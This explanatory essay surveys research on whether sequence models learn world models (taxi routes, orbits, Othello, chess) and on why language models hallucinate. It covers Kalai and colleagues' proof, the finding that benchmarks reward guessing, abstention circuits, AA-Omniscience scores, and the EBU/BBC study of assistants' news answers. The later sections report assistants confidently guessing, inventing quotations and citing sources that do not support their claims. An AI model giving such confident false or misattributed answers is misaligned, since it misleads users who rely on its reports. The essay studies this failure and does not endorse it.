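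The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid in one of two different situations but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each step a probability above 1%.

They also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

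| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with imitated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A system with the true map would score 1 on both tests and 100% throughout. One wrong turn barely affects someone who knows Manhattan, but it often ruined the route for the models trained on shortest routes.

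Vafa and colleagues used the routes each model produced to draw the street map those routes implied. They kept intersections in their real positions and used real streets wherever the routes allowed. Even the map from the random-route model, the best of the three, had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

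But the model with that impossible map still handled detours well, producing valid routes 97% of the time when each turn had a 50% chance of being replaced. A system with an incoherent map can therefore still be reliable in use, at least under the conditions its training covered.

All three models learned from accurate data about the same city, so accuracy can't explain why only one handled detours well. The most likely explanation is the range of routes, because a set of shortest routes has no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. The random-route model also had the most data, 91 million routes. However, the model trained with imitated traffic was as large as the random-route model and had ten times as many routes as the plain shortest-route model, but it handled detours no better than the plain one.

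The same gap appeared in commercial language models on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Its score on this test, called compression, was 0.21.

### Orbits and the law of gravitation

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses and could predict them almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later found laws that imply these ellipses and also apply to problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's laws.

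A model with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position in simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets and was recorded as a list of positions at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999).

This model produces only coordinates, so nobody can simply ask it for the law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues instead observed how it learned new tasks from a few examples. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others when it goes beyond them. That tendency is its inductive bias. Their inductive bias probe measures it as follows:

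1. Choose a world model to test for. It specifies the state, which is everything that determines what happens next. For an orbit under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state. For the orbits, each answer was a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on 100 examples of that task.
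4. Have the copy predict the answers for orbits outside those examples.
5. Repeat this for 100 invented tasks, and check whether the copies treat two orbits alike when their states are alike, and differently when their states differ.

No single prediction in step 4 counts as right or wrong, since the examples leave several answers open. The evidence is the pattern across all 100 tasks. When a system has a limited number of states and the answers are yes or no, two scores summarise that pattern:

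R-IB = P(same prediction for x and x′ | x and x′ are in the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction for x and x′ | x and x′ are in different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both R-IB and D-IB so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The probe uses both because a model that gave every input the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB but fail D-IB. Because orbits vary continuously, they compared the orbit model with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. The orbit model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

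They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. From the oracle's predictions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

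Symbolic regression returns a formula for any data, so the strange formulas mainly mean that the predictions were bad, not that the model had learned five different laws of gravity. A possible objection to the test is that a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the model could not have learned that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses. In the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, the force correctly weakened with distance, but the formula was still wrong.

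Continuing an ellipse doesn't require a concept of force, so training did little to push the model toward Newton's law. It rewarded the model for predicting orbits, which Kepler could do without that law, and the model learned to do the same. Defenders of pretraining, who use gravity as their example, therefore can't assume that training a model to predict almost perfectly will teach it the underlying rule. But the text they have in mind is more varied than a list of orbits, and a rule that covered all of it would simplify prediction more than a rule that covered only ellipses.

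Both of Vafa's experiments used grounded data, or at least data with the qualities people want from grounded data. The street map and Newton's equations generated the sequences, so every training example obeyed the rule that the model failed to learn. Bad data therefore can't explain the failures, and replacing opinions with accurate records would not by itself fix them. Sutton could easily accept this, since neither model acted and saw the result.

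The assumptions built into a network also affect what it learns from data. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data.

Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in the training data of large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. They repeated this for five solar systems, and most of the results were poor. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise the law themselves. The trial was small, used models from 2025, and doesn't show how they would do if told that the numbers were forces.

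### Board positions inside Othello models

The best evidence against the octopus argument comes from Othello, a game in which players place disks on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a model called Othello-GPT, which learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. The experimenters then trained a probe, a small separate program used to test whether a fact can be read from a network's internal activity. The probe could recover what occupied each square.

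A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the experimenters also edited the model's internal activity to match a different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the model's code is simple to read once each square is treated as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

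A model trained only on the names of moves thus formed a working picture of the board, which nobody had described to it. Bender and Koller could still reply that the model doesn't know what a disk is and couldn't pick an Othello board out of a pile of games. It recovered how the squares relate to one another, which is enough to choose a legal move.

Stricter tests give mixed results on how complete this knowledge is. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to two Othello models that had looked about equally good when examined with a probe. The model trained on randomly generated games passed, and almost all its moves were still legal after detours. The model trained on championship games failed as soon as detours began.

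The 2025 experiments tested five types of network on Othello. All five nearly always chose legal moves, but their inductive bias towards the board was weak. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had not improved either score.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The networks tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. One network had learned only as much about the board as its training task required. When they fine-tuned it to reproduce the whole board, it got squares wrong, but often in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

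That partial knowledge still helped with the new task of judging which colour had more disks. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. This fits Patel's view of pretraining as a head start better than it fits a simple verdict for or against "world models".

Researchers have looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary language. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) concluded that language models represent space and time, and Abdou and colleagues (2021) used colour to test whether text alone can teach a model how people perceive things. According to Vafa and colleagues, Patel and Pavlick (2022) found that larger models could connect direction words such as "north" with places on a grid, and could do the same on new grids. This is a small version of what Bender and Koller's octopus was supposed to be unable to do, but it depends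 on examples that link the words to the grid, which Bender and Koller would count as grounding.

### Chess rules and furnished rooms

A model that plays chess well may still have learned the rules slightly wrong. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on lists of chess moves and tested each against opponents that chose legal moves meant to provoke illegal replies. Every model made at least one illegal move.

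The model trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. The figure rose to 67% against an opponent that moved at random, and to 97% against one that used the model's probabilities to choose the move most likely to produce an error. The same model can therefore look fairly dependable or hopeless, depending on its opponent.

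More data helped. Against the random opponent, a model trained on 500,000 random games failed 95% of the time. But variety didn't help as it had with the taxis. A model trained on 8 million games between chess engines failed only 15% of the time against the same opponent, much less often than the one trained on 10 million random games. So random data don't always teach the rules better.

One of the opponents chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model relied on that reading, this opponent should have caused more illegal moves than random play. For the model trained on 10 million random games, it caused fewer, 54% against 67%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board a probe recovers has no causal role in choosing moves. This is hard to reconcile with the editing experiments on Othello. But their probes read only the network's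 last layer, so they might have missed a board that earlier layers use.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested language models on written descriptions of 100 simulated homes, in eight languages. The easiest questions asked for a stated fact about an object, while harder ones asked how directions change when the viewer moves or turns. Every model that could handle the easy questions lost more than half its score on the viewpoint questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on the easy questions in English and roughly 25% on the viewpoint questions.

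In a pilot study, Pan and colleagues gave the same text-only questions to native speakers of all eight languages, who scored 0% on viewpoint. These people had spent their lives moving around rooms, so the models' results don't prove that a system needs a body to understand space. Pan and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is keeping a whole described scene in working memory. Asking DeepSeek's model to reason step by step raised its viewpoint score by 32 points, which fits that explanation, though the same instruction lowered a smaller model's score by 16. Many of the 13 models are small or old, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

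### Where text is a good substitute for the world

The philosopher and linguist Brett Reynolds has tried to predict when learning from text should work. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026), he asks how a model's mistakes could be detected, leaving aside whether its words mean anything. Two identical sentences can differ greatly in this respect. If a calibrated instrument reports that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, a change in the sample would change the report, but if a model writes the same sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, nothing about the sample can affect what it writes.

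On this view, text has some value because it contains the results of much past measuring, arguing and correcting, which a model can learn. The quality of those results depends on the practice that produced them. Propaganda also contains clear patterns, but the corrections that shaped it were meant to persuade an audience. Even when the text is good, what the model learned from it is fixed once training ends, so a new discrepancy can affect the model's answers only if something else, such as a search tool or a sensor, brings it in.

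Reynolds treats Othello as the best case for learning from a record, because the list of moves contains everything needed to work out the board position and training penalises a model for violating the rules. He expects evidence of internal world models to be weaker where success depends on things the record leaves out, such as fresh measurements or changing local conditions.

The orbit experiment fits this account, since nothing in the training penalised an incorrect representation of force. The taxi experiment fits less well, because an origin and a list of turns determine where a taxi is, and training did penalise impossible turns. Two of the three models still failed to navigate correctly after a detour. Apparently, a record can be complete and accurate but leave out the situations in which someone will later need the rule.

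Reynolds predicts that language models without tools will perform well on subjects covered by many stable texts, and poorly on recent events, obscure facts, and anything that someone would have to look at or measure. He proposes ways to test these predictions. He also expects models to preserve general patterns better than particular details. For example, a model might format a citation correctly for its field but invent the author, title and page number.

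## Birthdays: false answers from models trained on true data

A model that formats a citation correctly but invents the author has learned a pattern without the particular fact. Birthdays show this more clearly, because any date is as plausible as the right one. When the computer scientist Adam Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

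*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary pretraining should lead to false statements even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

### Writing statements and judging them

The proof connects two tasks, writing statements and judging whether they are true. If a model gave true statements high probability and false ones almost none, anyone could use its probabilities to sort the true from the false. So if the training data don't contain enough information to tell them apart, a model that learns from the data will write some falsehoods, unless it only repeats the data or declines to answer.

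Each plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors, and we assume that the corpus contains only statements from V. A base model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E, which is the chance that a statement it writes is false.

Next comes a test that is half true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half false ones, picked evenly from E. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge: a statement counts as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Let err_iiv be the share of the test this judge gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that

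err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. It is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The second, δ, measures poor calibration. For all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, δ is the difference between their combined share of the model's output and their combined share of true text.

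The factor of two arises because err_iiv is the average of the judge's error rates on true and false statements, with each half of the test counting equally. If the judge wrongly accepts 4% of the false statements and wrongly rejects 30% of the true ones, err_iiv is 17%, half the sum of the two rates.

- Each false statement that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes these statements more often than an even draw from E would, which makes at least 4% of its output false.
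- The true statements that the judge rejects are 30% of true text. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's output also consists of statements with probabilities of 1/|E| or less. There are at most |V| valid statements among them, so these can make up no more than |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 30% is false.

Together that is 34%, or twice err_iiv, minus the corrections.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, which pushes a model towards the calibration that makes errors unavoidable. If δ is not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by the same factor would reduce the model's average penalty. A training algorithm that works by repeated small improvements should find this one.

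### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from the name. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by giving each question one correct answer, chosen at random, which the corpus either states or replaces with "I don't know". The once-seen rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm then produces a model for which

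err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so the once-seen rate is 20%. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a false date at least about 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small terms and say 20%. With only a million statements and the same once-seen rate, the third term grows to almost 12 points, and the minimum drops to about 8%.

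The model may remember everyone the corpus mentions only once. The once-seen rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the corpus, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. Even a model with perfect memory can only guess at those, and 364 of every 365 guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can come close to this minimum error rate.

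Because the rate counts questions by how often people ask them, it fits the everyday observation that models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong.

Some errors occur because the model cannot represent a pattern that is clear in the data. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but such a model uses only the words "out of" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues give a modern example, counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Their training data were probably similar, so the difference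 lies in the models.

### What the bound leaves open

The theorem supports Brette's conclusion that a base model will produce confident falsehoods, but his explanation is unnecessary because the corpus in the proof contains no contradictions. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real training text to make the problem worse. They add that post-training reduces some of the errors models copy from that text, including conspiracy theories, the kind Brette uses as his example.

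The problem also extends beyond text. The bound for arbitrary facts holds for any algorithm that learns from the same examples. A person who had never read or heard a stranger's birthday wouldn't know it either, but would normally admit that.

A language model can do that too, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, although many people have claimed that it is. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never makes a mistake, but it matches the corpus badly, so δ is large and the bound no longer requires any errors. Post-training can move a language model in this direction. GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

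Refusing to answer can also mean losing valid answers. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and co-authors showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output.

The proof also relies on simplifications, most of which the paper acknowledges. It assumes that the training data consists of questions and answers in the same proportions as users' questions. The paper calls this unrealistic, but says to expect more errors when the proportions differ. The proof also counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is entirely made up. The 20% figure applies only to facts without a pattern, so it doesn't estimate how often a model will be wrong about gravity or contract law, where one thing a model has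 read can help it work out another.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of false answers on the tests developers use to compare models. Developers could presumably train a model that can abstain to do so whenever it is unsure, but most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, even an answer with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this rule, and the tenth might still score an "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

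They propose telling the model, in the instructions for each question, to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

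| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading (t = 0) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some tests already penalise wrong answers, but their instructions usually don't state how large the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions because the right amount of caution depends on it. They also want it in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if nine others still rewarded guessing. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still earn points when the search finds nothing.

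This part of the theory is less well supported than the bound. The calculation proves that a model trained to maximise ordinary test scores should guess, and the survey of benchmarks makes the incentive plausible. Neither shows how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from that incentive, because developers may train with rewards that differ from public benchmarks.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

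A model might also guess because nothing in its internal activity distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones included questions with no definite answer and questions about a passage that doesn't contain the information.

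Nguyen and colleagues took each model's scores for the possible first tokens of its answer, separated those that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", from all the rest, and computed a margin:

Δ(x) = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model did next.

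When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the margin was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, where chance would be 50%. But the margin was still zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models tended to answer those anyway. That share ranged from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one of Google's Gemma models.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained adjustable gates that could turn down each part of a network, to find which parts determine the margin. Typically about 5% of them did. The parts that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small program that read the activity of these parts chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than using the margin did, and cut unnecessary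 abstentions by a factor of 2.5. A similar program worked on models of 27 to 35 billion parameters.

Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination is a failure of control and not of knowledge goes too far for birthdays. A passage that lacks the answer, or a question about the unknowable, contains a cue the model can detect, but a question about an obscure person's birthday has the same wording as one about Einstein's. Even if the model made the best possible use of an internal signal that ranks 81% of pairs correctly, it would still make many mistakes. Still, the result suggests that developers can improve abstention without adding facts to the corpus. It is also compatible with Kalai's account, since training that rewards guessing could be why the late signal is weak.

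### Closed-book tests in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises false answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions, which come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory. (Search helps but doesn't eliminate false answers: on a different benchmark, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without it and 30% with it.)

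The main score runs from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. This is the same as Kalai's rule with a threshold of 0.5, except that Kalai would also state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, the technology news site The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. By August 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 43, for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 at the start of November, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

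The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It failed to give the right answer to 43% of the questions and gave a wrong one to 86% of those, or about 37% of the whole test. Of the questions it tried to answer, it got roughly 40% wrong, not 86%.

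A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. In August, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A program that refused every question would score 0%.

The November figures show how much a model's policy on guessing can affect its score. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and left most of the rest unanswered. On an ordinary test, Claude would score nine points higher than Gemini. If the test deducted nine points for each error, as with a threshold of 0.9, Gemini would still have a positive total and Claude would be at about −130.

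The score of 54 alone can't establish that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, though Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes it as a sign that they are. A model that answered 54% of these questions correctly and declined the rest would get the same score without misleading anyone. The test also now leaves out the questions that most models get right. The 5% of questions that Gemini answered wrongly, despite having the option to abstain, are better evidence against full reliability.

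Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the benchmark's public and private questions and found that the averages differed by only 0.2 points. Training on the public questions is therefore unlikely to be a general explanation for the improvement, though it might account for some of it. The scores fit Kalai's claim that errors are unavoidable only for a base model, but they can't confirm his theory about grading because they don't show how Google trained Gemini to abstain.

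### Simple questions, asked again and again

Obscure facts are hard for everyone, but *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers in November (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), uses questions that most people find easy and tests whether models get them right every time. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models answer each prompt in a single reply, without tools.

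The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five scored 100% on the most lenient measure, which gives credit for a family of related prompts if the model can succeed within four tries. The strict measure requires the model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts, and on it the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. So a model that answers 97% of prompts correctly may still fail somewhere in about one family out of seven. Among the 12 models whose scores the paper highlights, the lowest strict score was 18.6%, although all 12 scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure.

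The models evidently have the ability, since they succeed on some attempts. Facts missing from the training data can't explain these failures, and false statements in the data are an unlikely cause, because 73% of the wrong answers involved identifying what was in a picture. These failures are more like the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" than the invented birthdays. But longer reasoning, which solved the letter-counting problem, helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

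Kelly and colleagues chose their starting questions partly because at least one of five leading models had failed each one at least once in four tries. They also selected for failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general, and that rate is probably lower than the failure rate on the exam.

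## News questions: what search adds and what it lets in

The exam of simple questions gave models no tools, but popular assistants can now search the web while they answer. Search can help fill gaps in training data. A model that never read a stranger's birthday can look it up, and a model whose training ended in February can find out who won an election in June. Search also answers part of Sutton's objection, because an event that contradicts what the model learned can now change its answer. But the model learns of the event only through somebody's report, and the web contains the same mixture of fact, error and propaganda as the training corpus.

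### How an assistant answers with search

The harness gives the model one function for searching and usually another for opening pages. An answer then takes five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. The model decides whether to search. It may answer from memory when its memory is out of date.
2. It writes a query, which may leave out a name or date that matters.
3. The search engine returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts called snippets, and the model chooses which pages to open, if any. The pages may be old, partisan or satirical.
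4. The model writes an answer with the retrieved text added to its input. It still predicts one token at a time, and nothing forces the result to agree with the page.
5. It adds citations. A link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim or even contradicts it.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched PayPal's own site for Chriss's name, received 18 results and, without opening any of them, answered yes, citing an outdated article on that site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna was right to search, but including Chriss's name in the query probably favoured pages that named him as chief executive.

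### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of assistants on news questions and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences and included ones such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

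Journalists then judged 2,709 answers on five points: accuracy, whether the sources supported the claims, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added value judgements that the cited source didn't contain, and whether it gave enough context. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy with 20% and missing context with 14%. An answer could be entirely correct and still count towards the 45% because the assistant gave no source, so that figure isn't the share of answers that were false.

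Sourcing also explains most of the difference between the assistants. Gemini had significant issues of some kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. But all four had significant accuracy issues at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. Gemini's sourcing was much worse than the others', with significant issues in 72% of its answers, and 42% of its answers had no link to any specific page. It often wrote "according to CBC News" or something similar, then linked to other outlets or to nothing.

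Some of the false answers were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the current Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot made this error even though it gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other false answers relied on unsuitable pages. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" based on a BBC article from 2006, and Perplexity presented a satirical column about Tesla drivers as fact. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations, some of which didn't exist.

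Results varied widely with the subject of the question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 47% of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had changed from day to day, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra ones individual broadcasters added. EBU connects this with Kalai's argument that developers' tests reward guessing.

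The study has some weaknesses as a measure of ordinary use. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material may have caused some of the sourcing failures, and the EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without finding a page. The judges also had a stake in the outcome, since they were assessing how assistants treated their own employers' work, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright. That stake is a reason for caution about their judgements of tone and context, but less so about factual errors such as the one about the dead Pope.

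The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds, and the share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used only free ones, so the comparison may understate the progress. It covers 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second.

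The EBU does not appear to have repeated the full international study since. In January 2026 the Polish readership research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a replication in Polish. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes the replication's results as close to those from other languages and countries. But the international figures are for models from mid-2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which developers have since replaced several times.

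### The same questions with and without search

The EBU study didn't test any assistant with search switched off, so it doesn't show whether search helped. Measuring the effect of search requires questions the model can't already answer from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a set of factual tests for language models, explains that it is hard to guarantee a question meets this requirement, because models differ in their training data and in when that data ends. Its search questions are therefore mostly about obscure subjects or require several facts.

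Walters and colleagues instead used dates, collecting 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers had reported for the models tested. The facts included football transfers, company revenues, deaths and new warnings on drug labels. For each fact, they asked the models to judge the accuracy of two claims separately, one with the current value and one with the outdated value, so guessing would be right about half the time.

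They tested Luna with OpenAI's own search tool. For each fact, they also gave Luna and several open models the same ten search results, which always included a page with the right answer. The percentages below leave out cases where the model said it couldn't verify the claim.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's search | 55.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fixed results | 54.6% | 89.6% |
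| gpt-oss-120b, fixed results | 51.0% | 93.1% |
| gemma-4-31b, fixed results | 45.7% | 77.2% |
| qwen3-8b, fixed results | 58.4% | 85.4% |

Without search, all the models were close to guessing. With OpenAI's search, Luna gave a verdict on 443 claims and was wrong on only 11. Without search, it gave a verdict on only 345. Open questions, such as which club a player belongs to, were harder. Luna got 23.3% right without search and 93.5% with it.

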